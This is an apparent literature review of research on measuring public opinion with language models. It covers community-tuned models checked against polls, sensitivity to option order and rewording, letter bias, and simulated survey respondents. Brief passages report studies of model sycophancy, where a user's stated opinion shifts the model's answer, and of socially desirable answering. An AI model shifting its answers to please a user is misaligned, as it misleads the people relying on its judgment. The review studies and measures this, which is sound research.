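Subtracting the generic model's counts from the tuned model's removes the prompt's effect only if that effect is the same in both models, and fine-tuning can easily change it. After "I like very much", the tuned OPT often named cities and companies. The generic OPT wrote about ideas and games instead and mentioned only one city and one company in 1,000 outputs, so subtracting its counts changes almost nothing.

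Subtracting a generic model's sentiment from a tuned model's also leaves in any overall change of tone. A model tuned on an angry forum will probably be more negative than a generic model about cars, cyclists and the weather, whatever the forum's members think of each. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) mostly compares sentiment within a single tuned model, because the themes of different forums provoke different amounts of emotion. This removes the overall tone but keeps any bias the model had before tuning. Measuring the gap in sentiment between two subjects in the tuned model, then subtracting the same gap in the generic model, would deal with both problems, but the prompt's effect still might not cancel.

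### Checks against surveys

Several researchers have compared tuned models with polls, because real opinions are more complex than planted ones. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on about 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. For each of 30 people and groups, such as Joe Biden and labor unions, they generated 1,000 tweets with each model and used the average sentiment to predict which party felt warmer towards the subject. They compared these predictions with the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, using its April 2020 responses from 3,080 adults.

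The prediction was right 84.67% of the time when the prompt was just the name, 96.00% when "is" or "are" was added, 91.33% with "is a", and 97.33% with "is the". These scores look less impressive next to the baselines. Always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%, and averaging the sentiment of real tweets that contained the surnames, without a language model, scored 93.33%. With 30 questions, the best prompt beat the tweet search by about one question, and the researchers could identify that prompt only by checking it against the survey.

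About two-thirds of the tweets generated with that prompt also appeared word for word in the training data, so the model was partly retrieving existing tweets, as a search engine would. Jiang and colleagues recommend less training and more random sampling to reduce the copying. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) still presents CommunityLM as a scalable instrument for measuring partisan worldviews, which is optimistic given these results.

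Finer distinctions are much harder to recover. *Reading Between the Tweets* (He, Rao and colleagues, 2024) used the same four prompts on models of 20 Twitter communities with mixed politics. Its best method also trained each community's model on tweets from the communities that the community's members retweeted. When this method ranked the communities by their warmth towards one person or group, the average rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.47 to 0.50, depending on the prompt. When it ranked people and groups by how warmly one community felt towards them, the correlation was only 0.07 to 0.16.

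The higher figures are also less informative. No survey of these communities existed, so He and colleagues built the reference from national ratings by liberals and conservatives, weighted by each community's share of liberal and conservative tweets. For any one person being rated, this formula ranks the communities strictly by how liberal they are. Ranking the rated people within a single community is closer to what a poll does, and the models recovered very little of that ranking.

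A group can also be defined by the news it follows. In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) tuned BERT, a model that fills in blanks, on news from outlets such as Fox News and NPR. They turned survey questions about COVID-19 into sentences with a missing word and scored each answer by dividing the tuned model's probability for it by the untuned model's. These scores had a correlation of 0.458 with the answers of people who relied on the outlet used for tuning, compared with 0.274 for untuned BERT.

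Two methods of paraphrasing the sentences gave correlations of 0.500 and 0.406, so the result was fairly robust to wording. This may be partly because the researchers added up the probabilities of synonyms. When they counted only the exact answer word, the correlation fell to 0.190. For questions about consumer confidence, the correlation was 0.104, and it was especially weak for questions about people's own past finances, which the news doesn't cover. Chu and colleagues stress that the models cannot replace surveys.

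Changes over time may be easier to measure than levels. Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B separately on each of 35 weeks of tweets from a panel of British users, then asked each version the pollster YouGov's question about mood. They also tested the method on known mixtures of tweets, ranging from all happy to all sad. The probability of answering "happy" rose almost linearly with the share of happy tweets in the training data.

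On the real tweets, the estimates for "scared", "sad", "happy" and several other moods rose and fell with the survey results, but "optimistic" moved strongly in the opposite direction. A conventional emotion classifier had the same problem with "optimistic", which suggests that people express optimism differently on Twitter and in surveys. A method can therefore accurately recover what people tweet without recovering what they would tell a pollster.

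Training for longer made the models better at predicting tweets but worse at matching the survey. Ahnert and colleagues also point out that the relative probabilities of the answers at any one time come from the original training. Their method can detect a rise in fear, but not whether more people are scared than happy.

### Survey answers and historical texts

Some recent projects fine-tune models on survey answers instead of free writing. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports better predictions of how groups answer, including for groups and topics outside the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that about 3,000 human answers were enough to bring the typical diversity of a model's answers within 10% of the real population's, for all twelve combinations of model and survey.

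*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) argues that survey fine-tuning erases differences between cultures. Both findings could be true, since a model might give each country a realistic spread of answers and still make the countries too similar. Survey fine-tuning also needs an existing survey, which fits the more modest aim in the title of *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026).

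Other projects still begin with a community's own writing. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024) uses GPT-4o to turn the writing into questions and answers, then tunes another model on them and surveys it. The format suits instruction-tuned models, but the results also reflect GPT-4o's interpretation of the community. *Handle with CARE* (2026) instead describes the community in the prompt, much like a persona prompt. In tests on 207 Reddit communities, this greatly improved how well Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced their attitudes.

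A more radical option is to train a model from scratch on a population's text, which leaves no generic model to subtract. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this with 54 billion tokens of historical text in *A Language Model from 1913*. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) describe and use Talkie, a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens of text published before 1930.

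*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested Talkie and modern models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Some questions call for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s. The researchers compared the probabilities that open models assigned to authentic and wrong passages. Talkie did best, preferring an authentic passage 24.9% of the time, compared with 8% to 10% for untuned Qwen models.

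When the models wrote their own passages, the order changed. The chat version of Talkie scored 32.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where authentic passages average about 90. GPT-5.4's score also depended on the description of the writer, falling from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers paired the questions with the wrong descriptions.

Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is yet a firm basis for studying how likely a statement was in a given period. They also note that published writing over-represents elites. Yakura and colleagues caution that a conversation with such a model does not establish what people at the time believed. There are no opinion polls for most of this period, so researchers can check the models only against other things people wrote.

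## Experiments that reword or reformat the same question

The prompts "it is really bad" and "I like very much" call for different responses, so some difference in the output is justified. A stricter test of prompt sensitivity keeps the question the same and changes only its wording or layout. Researchers have mostly run this test on instruction-tuned models that must choose from a list of answers.

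### Seven ways to change a prompt

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual questions with opinion questions, using models from four families: Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The factual questions came from MMLU and ARC, two collections of exam-style questions, and from CulturalBench-Easy, which tests knowledge of different cultures. The opinion questions came from the World Values Survey; ValueBench, a collection of questions about values; and the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. The models had to choose one labelled option, and the researchers set the temperature to 0 to rule out sampling noise.

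For each question and each kind of change, the researchers calculated a consistency ratio:

C = (number of variants that got the most common answer) ÷ (number of variants that got a valid answer)

Suppose a researcher words the car-ban question in ten ways, and a model answers "agree" seven times, "disagree" twice and "strongly disagree" once. The ratio is 0.7. A model that never changes its answer scores 1. With four options, the ratio can't fall below 0.25, because the most common answer must make up at least a quarter of the total. The ratio also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. It would still be 0.7 if the other three answers had all been "strongly agree".

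| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Options in a different order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Different layout (spacing, capitals, separators) | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different option labels (such as numbers for letters) | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
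| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Reordering the options affected answers far more than changing words did. Reordering and layout changes both had a larger effect on opinion questions than on factual ones, and these two changes in presentation account for about two-thirds of the gap between the opinion and factual averages. The gap almost disappears when words are replaced with near-synonyms.

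The models also differed. For example, reordering affected Qwen less than it affected the other three, but it still affected Qwen more than rewording did. Kamal and colleagues conclude that no single robustness score can describe a model, because the effect of a change depends on both the model and the questions.

The study has important limits. It covers only forced-choice answers, which can differ from what a model writes freely. It names the model families but not the exact versions or sizes, so readers can't tell whether the results come from very small models. The paraphrases also reworded the instruction rather than the opinion statement, whose wording is what survey researchers usually worry about.

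### How much does option order matter?

The figures for reordering are suspiciously low. A model's consistency on factual questions can't be lower than its accuracy. If it gives the right answer to 80% of the variants, the most common answer must account for at least 80% of them. An average consistency of 0.485 therefore means the models got at most 48.5% of the reordered factual prompts right. For comparison, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B scored 67% and 78% on MMLU with the options in their usual order, in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

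Kamal and colleagues may have used weaker models, or reordering the options may have made answers much less consistent. The scoring could also be responsible. They explain how they translated substitute labels back to the original ones, but for reordered options they mention only tracking the correct answer, which opinion questions don't have. If the scoring compared letters rather than the answers they stood for, a model with perfectly stable opinions would have looked inconsistent.

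Other evidence supports the direction of the result, if not its size. Liu and colleagues tested five versions of a prompt on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using questions from the same Pew surveys as Santurkar and colleagues. For each version, they calculated how often a model's choice differed from its choice under each of the other four, then averaged the four rates. They compared the content of the chosen options, so the scoring problem doesn't arise.

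| Version of the prompt | Disagreement with the other versions (range over three models) |
|---|---|
| Options in reverse order | 47–51% |
| Letters instead of numbers | 34–45% |
| Original version, with numbers | 36–39% |
| Asks which statement is closer to the model's own view | 29–38% |
| Adds that there is no right answer | 28–41% |

Reversing the order caused the most disagreement in all three models. The other figures are high partly because each includes a comparison with the reversed version. Liu and colleagues also chose questions that divide people, keeping only those on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers.

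Their study mainly examined how training on opinions changes a model. They trained base models on survey answers, varying the share that matched one group's majority view from 0% to 100%, and measured how often the trained model sided with that group. Rewording the test prompt made little difference. Reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the trend, so that the more a model had trained on one group's answers, the more it seemed to side with the other group. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers as well as certain opinions. A researcher who used only the reversed prompt would have drawn the opposite conclusion about the training's effect.

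*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between wording and order. It measures how much pressure from a user's opinion shifts a model's answer to each question. For OLMo-3 7B Instruct, an open model, the pattern of shifts across questions was nearly the same with two wordings of the opinion (a reliability of 0.92) but unrelated with two orders of the answers (−0.01). The near-zero reliability depends on measuring the shifts in probabilities. In log odds, which spread out probabilities near 0 and 1, the reliability across orders was between 0.57 and 0.71.

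Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, found a much smaller effect of order. They gave six models 239 policy statements from voting advice applications (websites that match voters with parties) in seven European countries. They presented each statement with six instructions. Three were personal, such as "Do you agree or disagree?", and three were impersonal, such as a request to classify the statement as favorable or detrimental. Each instruction had two versions, with the answer words in opposite orders. The models were substantially reliable when the order changed, although the smallest Llama 2 model was unreliable with some instructions. Reliability did not differ significantly between personal and impersonal instructions.

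Two differences in design could explain the milder result. Ceron and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each prompt and compared the most frequent stance, so a fall in agreement from 80% to 60% would not count as a change. Their prompts also named two answers within a sentence instead of listing lettered options. Labels seem to contribute to the problem, since Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* that instruction-tuned models became more consistent under random ordering when the options had no labels.

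### Paraphrases, negations and opposites

Ceron and colleagues also reworded the statements themselves, which Kamal and colleagues mostly did not do. Each statement had three paraphrases, a negated version with a word such as "not", and an opposite version that reversed the meaning without a negation. A respondent with stable opinions should give the same answer to a paraphrase and the reverse answer to a negation or an opposite.

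To measure this they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For negations and opposites, more negative values are better. For comparison, six students responded to a sample of 50 statements and to one paraphrase, the negation and the opposite of each.

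| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

The largest Llama model handled paraphrases about as well as the students did. No model did nearly as well as the students on negations and opposites, so models often agreed both with a policy and with a statement that it should not go ahead, or rejected both. The students were not perfect either, which suggests some of the reversed statements were hard to interpret.

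Reversing a question can still change the opinions that more recent models appear to express. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tests whether models lean towards or against acting, by asking questions such as whether an action would be wise. Each of five rewordings in the same direction, such as "appropriate" in place of "wise", preserved a lean against acting in at least 15 of the 16 models. Under three reversed wordings, four models, including three from the Qwen3.5 family, switched to an apparent lean towards acting. These four had answered "No" to most questions in either direction, so their apparent caution under the original wording was a preference for the word "No", which paraphrases in the same direction could not have revealed.

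*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) has the largest set of paraphrased opinion questions among these experiments. Alhetelah and Ahmad used GPT-4o-mini to write 200 questions on technology, public policy, work and education, with five paraphrases of each. One of them checked the paraphrases and corrected about 7%. Five models then had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature 0. The average consistency ratio was about 0.91 for DeepSeek Reasoner, slightly lower for Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 0.90 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored lower.

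Even a ratio of 0.90 allows for many changed answers. With five paraphrases, an average of half an answer per question differed from the majority. If these differences were spread as widely as possible, half of the questions had one paraphrase with a different answer. If they were as concentrated as possible, about a sixth of the questions were affected. A model that chose "Yes" or "No" at random with equal probability would score 0.69 on average, so the useful part of the scale is fairly short.

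The models differ more clearly on kappa. Alhetelah and Ahmad compared each model's answers to the original questions with its answers to the paraphrases. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.67 for the three steadier models but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. A low kappa alongside fairly high consistency usually means that a model gives one answer most of the time. For example, a model that answers "Yes" to 90% of prompts regardless of their content will match itself 82% of the time by chance, so if it matches itself 88% of the time, kappa is only 0.33. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 also gave the same answer as each other to 92.9% of prompts, which would fit with both favoring the same answer.

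Some of the changed answers may have been justified. In the example the paper prints, the original question asks whether higher education should be free for students, and one paraphrase asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Rent and food are financial burdens too, so a person could reasonably answer "Yes" to the original and "No" to the paraphrase. Models can also change their answers after tiny edits that could not justify a change. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases for each World Values Survey question and found that models sometimes gave different answer distributions when "God" was written without a capital letter or "organisation" was spelled with a z.

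That is compatible with the high scores for spelling and synonyms in Kamal and colleagues' study, because their consistency ratio counts only the model's top answer, which can stay the same while the distribution shifts.

### Separating the prompt's effect from the model's uncertainty

The number of answers that change depends both on how much a prompt moves a model's probabilities and on how close to even those probabilities already were. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors for the Political Compass Test in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format, option order and other features. For each of the 62 propositions, they calculated an expected score and its variance from the model's probabilities for all four options, instead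 of taking a single answer.

For a score C and a prompt s, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Debevc and colleagues divide the variation in a model's answers into two parts. Response entropy is the average spread of the model's answers to a fixed prompt, and prompt sensitivity is the spread of its average score across prompts.

Temperature can change how the variance in a model's answers divides between response entropy and prompt sensitivity. Suppose "agree" scores 1 and "disagree" scores −1, and a model agrees with the car ban 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another. The total variance is 1, of which 0.99 is response entropy and 0.01 is prompt sensitivity. At a temperature of 0, the model always agrees under the first wording and always disagrees under the second, so the total variance is still 1, but all of it is prompt sensitivity.

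In their four largest models, Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature left the total variation roughly unchanged but shifted it from response entropy to prompt sensitivity, especially in the Qwen models. This affects how to interpret studies that use a temperature of 0, including those of Kamal and colleagues and of Alhetelah and Ahmad. If models are less certain about opinions than about facts, which seems likely, a temperature of 0 would make opinion answers look more sensitive to the prompt than factual answers, even if rewording changed the probabilities of both equally.

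To compare the prompt's effect with that of a real political difference, the researchers also told the models to answer as people with different political positions, such as a libertarian on the left or an authoritarian on the right, and measured how far apart the scores were. The distance between personas grew with model size, but the effects of language, instructions and answer format remained. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. That was usually too little to change the order of the personas, but it could matter when comparing two models with similar scores.

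Option order can have a much larger effect if researchers don't control for it. A model that ignored the propositions and always chose the first option, "Strongly Disagree", would score 4.36 points towards authoritarian on the social axis. Debevc and colleagues averaged over four arrangements of the options and their labels, so that such a model would score zero. However, this means a score near zero no longer shows that a model is moderate. The smallest model they tested, with 1 billion parameters, looked centrist, but its answers to individual propositions pointed in either political direction equally often, as random answers would.

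Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, made a similar comparison using personality questionnaires and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They gave 13 small open models five personas, and wrote five equivalent versions of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the option symbols. Combining these versions gave 625 prompts per item for each persona. On average, switching between two of these prompts moved the answers by 0.5 to 1.05 points on a five-point scale. In most models, the instruction and the symbols mattered more than the wording of the item or the persona. For many items, these supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did.

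The two results are compatible because the comparison depends on how relevant the personas are to the questions. Debevc and colleagues described political positions to models taking a political test. Schwager and colleagues used general descriptions of people, which they acknowledge may contain too little about personality to determine the answers. They also didn't vary the order of the options, so they may have underestimated the total effect of the prompt.

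### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger models usually answer more consistently when a question is paraphrased. In Ceron and colleagues' tests, kappa was 0.52 for the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.89 for the largest. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes switched between voting for and against a motion when the prompt changed, while larger ones such as GPT-3.5 were highly stable. The overall political pattern was the same under every paraphrase, even for the models whose individual votes changed.

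The trend is less clear among small models. In Schwager and colleagues' study, between 3 and 14 billion parameters, larger Ministral models were more sensitive to the prompt than smaller ones, while larger Qwen models were slightly less sensitive. Very small models can also look stable because they fail to process part of the prompt, which is how Schwager and colleagues explain why Llama 3.2 1B hardly reacted to some of the changes.

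Instruction tuning has a more consistent effect. Kandlinger and colleagues tested eight open models before and after instruction tuning, using 1,235 opinion questions. They used five versions of each question's answer scale, which differed in wording, number of options or direction. They also put the options in six different orders. The base models favored options near the start of the list, were strongly affected by labels, and sometimes gave opposite opinions in response to different versions of the same question. Instruction tuning reduced response variance by about 50%. Ceron and colleagues also tested base models but left them out of their results because none gave reliable answers.

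Lower variance makes a model's answers more reliable but not necessarily more valid. The tuned model that gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99% would probably pass a paraphrase test, because a small shift in its probabilities would not change its answer. Instruction tuning also has several stages, and not all of them help. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that in OLMo-3 7B Instruct, bias from the order of the answers became more variable across questions during the stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

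Alhetelah and Ahmad argue that alignment methods and reasoning matter more for stability than model size does. Their results fit that view, since Llama 3 70B did worse than models designed for speed or for reasoning. But they tested only five models, four of undisclosed size, so they couldn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used small open models, because researchers can read their probabilities and run hundreds of prompts cheaply. There is less evidence on stronger models. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 political issues with several prompting methods. In 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs (55%), the model's stance stayed the same under every method. GPT-5 and GPT-4o changed less than OpenAI's smaller "mini" models. Changing the language altered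 the stance in 30 pairs, 3 of them for GPT-5. Changing the language is a harder test than paraphrasing, because a model may draw on different arguments in Turkish and in Greek when asked about a dispute between Turkey and Greece.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested eight models, including two stronger ones, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model's answers to a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive varied little over ten runs. Adding a sentence such as "You are a philosopher." barely changed the answers. The same sentences had a larger effect on a second survey of 42 questions about subjects such as human nature and morality, so a model that is stable on one questionnaire may not be stable on another. These prompts add information instead of rewording the question, so they are only indirect evidence about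 prompt sensitivity.

The most reassuring result on option order comes from *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that measures authoritarian attitudes in models including Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. Reversing the options changed the average score by only about 0.03, and the models' scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93 for closed questions and 0.73 for open-ended ones. Newer models may well be less sensitive to order than the small models that Liu and colleagues tested, but the two studies also measured different things. If reversing the options makes 20 out of 100 answers more authoritarian and another 20 less so, the average stays about the same even though 40 answers have changed. A benchmark average can therefore be reliable enough to rank models even when the answer to any single question is not.

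## Comparing models with human survey respondents

People also change their answers when the form of a question changes, an effect survey researchers call response bias. For example, people tend to choose options near the top of a written list, but near the end of a list an interviewer reads aloud. The strong effect of option order that Kamal and colleagues found in models could therefore be an imitation of a human habit. Researchers have tested this idea by changing the questions they give models in ways known to affect people. They have also removed the effects of format from models' answers and compared the adjusted answers with real survey results.

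### A-bias and averaging over orderings

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from the small version of GPT-2 to GPT-4. The US Census Bureau runs this survey every year to ask about matters such as sex, education, health insurance and income. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people. The prompts didn't describe a person for the model to imitate. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they took each model's answers from the probabilities it assigned to the options' letters.

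With the options in the survey's own order, the letters affected the answers more than the questions did. The researchers measured this with A-bias:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

Here k is the number of options, and P(A) is the average probability that the model picks the letter A when the options are in random order. Each option is then labeled A equally often, so a model that responded only to the options' content would have P(A) = 1/k.

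Suppose a model answering the car-ban question picks A with a probability of 0.70 when A means "Yes" and 0.60 when A means "No". Its average probability of picking A is 0.65, which is 0.15 above an even split, so its A-bias is 0.15. The probability of "Yes" is 0.70 in the first order and 0.40 in the second, and averaging the two gives an adjusted answer of 55% yes. A researcher who used only one order would have reported a clear majority, either 70% for the ban or 60% against it.

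All the models had a substantial A-bias, a tendency to choose the answer labelled A. It was especially strong in models with no more than a few billion parameters, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. On the question about sex, GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with too many men or too many women, depending on which option came first. Since A normally comes first, the measure combines a preference for the letter with a preference for the position, so the researchers also moved the letter A to random positions. The bias persisted, and a human-like preference for the top of the list would not explain that.

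To remove these effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all possible orderings of the answer options, or over a large sample of them when there were too many. After averaging, the base models gave each of a question's k options a probability of about 1/k, regardless of the question or the model's size.

These uniform answers are not evidence of balanced opinions, because a model that always picked A would produce the same result. The same is true of the averaged scores on the Political Compass Test.

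Shuffling the options has since become a built-in feature of survey software for language models. *QSTN* (2025) can shuffle or reverse both questions and options, and *Anamnesis* (2026) randomizes the order of some answer scales because Pew did the same for its human respondents.

### Why some groups look "best represented"

Near-uniform answers make it hard to tell which group's opinions a model shares. Suppose a model gives each of two options a probability of 0.5, while one group of respondents splits 55 to 45 and another splits 90 to 10. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between model and group is 0.005 for the first group and 0.51 for the second, so the model looks about a hundred times closer to the first. The second group's figure would be the same if it had split 10 to 90, so the comparison reflects only how evenly each group is divided.

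This may explain some of what Santurkar and colleagues found. In their study, base models most closely matched people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and poorly matched widowed people and people over 65. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked the same Pew surveys. Within income, ideology and religion, the groups that seemed well represented were those whose answers were spread most evenly across the options. Widowed people and people over 65 had the least evenly spread answers in their categories. The researchers found the same pattern in international surveys covering about 2,300 questions and 60 countries. A ranking of groups by how closely a model matches them can therefore depend more on how evenly each group's answers are spread than on the model.

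Large instruction-tuned models are a partial exception. After averaging, the spread of their answers varied more from question to question. Instruction tuning also moved answers closer to the census in models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The census questions are also an odd test for a model with no persona prompt, since it has no sex or income to report. The opinion survey results are more relevant, but they come from models released by 2024.

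### Do the same changes affect people and models?

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models share five response biases that earlier research found in people.

| Response bias | Change to the question | Typical human reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Asks for agreement with one view instead of offering two | More agreement |
| Allow/forbid asymmetry | Uses "forbidden" instead of "not allowed" | Different answers, although the two mean the same |
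| Response order | Reverses the list of options | In written surveys, options do better at the top |
| Opinion floating | Adds "Don't know" to a scale with a middle option | People without a view spread over both |
| Odd/even scale | Removes the middle option | Answers stay near the midpoint instead of moving to the extremes |

The researchers also made three kinds of typo that people generally read past: a wrong letter in a word, two swapped letters, and a word with its middle letters scrambled. Starting from Pew survey questions, they made 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions, 739 for the response biases and 1,839 for the typos. Each of nine models (seven based on Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5) answered each version 50 times. For each bias, the researchers tested whether the relevant answers became more or less common on average.

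A human-like model would have shifted its answers in the expected direction for all five biases and been unaffected by typos. No model did both, and typos significantly changed every model's answers. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest, but typos still significantly changed its answers to the questions used for three of the five biases.

Training on human feedback seemed to make models react even less like people to changes in a question. The chat versions of Llama 2 were generally less sensitive than the base versions to the changes that affect people, and more sensitive to typos. How well a model matched human survey results was also a poor guide to whether it would react to question wording as people do.

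The results for option order need some caution because the paper's formula for this bias may contain a misprint. As printed, it gives a positive score when an option is chosen more often after moving to the end of the list, yet the paper treats positive scores as human-like and describes the human bias as a preference for the top. The human reactions also come from earlier studies, so nobody checked how people respond to these particular pairs of questions.

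Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They put 62 World Values Survey questions to nine instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each question had an original version and 11 altered ones, and each model answered every version 25 times. All nine models chose the same option more often when it came last than when it came first. For Llama 3.1 8B the increase was over 2,000%, so it must have chosen the option less than 5% of the time when it came first. Some larger models also moved towards the center of a scale when it had an explicit middle option, as people do. The other human biases did not appear consistently across models.

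The two studies' findings differ partly because they used different models and questions. Tjuatja and colleagues tested older models, some of them base models, on American opinion questions with lettered options. Rupprecht and colleagues tested newer, tuned models on questions about values with numbered scales.

The two studies also defined "human-like" differently. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for a full set of human reactions and no reaction to typos, while Rupprecht and colleagues looked for any individual bias that resembled a human one. People taking written surveys don't tend to prefer the last option, but Rupprecht and colleagues compared this preference to surveys in which people hear the options. Since people favor the first options in some settings and the last in others, almost any consistent effect of order will resemble some human bias. The written survey seems the more natural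 comparison for a text prompt.

The last-option effect is harder to interpret for two reasons. First, reversing the list also moved "Don't know" from last place to first. Second, the paper describes the numbers as staying in order while the options change places, but in its printed example each number moves with its option, so readers can't tell whether the position or the number caused the shift.

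Rupprecht and colleagues also report that larger models are more robust, but their measure favors models that always give the same answer. It counts how often the 25 answers to an altered question have exactly the same distribution as the 25 answers to the original. Because of sampling noise, a model that agreed 60% of the time under both versions would match only about 12% of the time.

### Hiding the purpose of a question

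People often give answers that they think others will approve of, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Researchers can reduce it by asking people to judge an imaginary person with many randomly varied attributes, which makes the study's purpose less obvious. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, ran four such experiments with about 500 people each and with eleven open models.

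In one experiment, participants rated how socially close they could imagine being to the person described. They gave lower ratings to Muslims, to people from predominantly Muslim countries and, above all, to unemployed people. Some models rated people from Syria higher than people from Poland or Ukraine, and the instruction-tuned Llama 70B gave unemployed people the highest ratings.

Weeber and colleagues conclude that this method hides the purpose from people but not from models. Mentioning a marginalized group seems to trigger socially acceptable answers learned in training, while negative biases against such groups still appear in less direct tests. Models share the human bias in a sense, but the technique that reduces it in people doesn't seem to work on them. The 2024 paper *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* found social desirability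 bias in all the models tested when they answered personality questionnaires, and it was stronger in larger and newer ones.

### The August 2026 audit of simulated respondents

Most of these experiments asked models for their own answers. Simulated respondents are given a persona in the prompt, so the near-uniform answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found may not apply to them. To be useful, simulated respondents should also reproduce the relationships between people's answers to different questions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that a model can closely match human answers to each question on average without reproducing these relationships.

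Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, which had 68 items about work performance, work engagement and attitudes to change. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education, role and sector, and asked the models to answer as each person.

Researchers scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 by comparing it with all 263 employees. The comparison covered the distribution of answers, the correlations between items, the consistency of a scale, a chain of effects between attitudes, engagement and performance, and differences between groups. They also scored a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates random respondents with realistic answer frequencies and correlations but no understanding of the questions.

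| Source of the 100 sets of answers | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| The 100 employees themselves | 0.886 |
| Copula based on the other 163 employees | 0.824 |
| Best model (MiniMax M3) | 0.814 |
| Worst model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.586 |
| Average of all the models' answers | 0.560 |

The best model did about as well as a method that uses no language model. Combining models gave worse results because averaging removed the differences between individuals.

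There is still a good case for simulated respondents. The copula needs real answers to the same questionnaire, while a language model can respond to a question that nobody has asked before. The models also got the direction of many effects right. In 36 of the 37 models, better attitudes to change went with higher engagement and, through engagement, better performance, as they did among the employees. Changing a persona from a non-manager to a manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider this good enough for a pilot study that needs only the direction of an effect.

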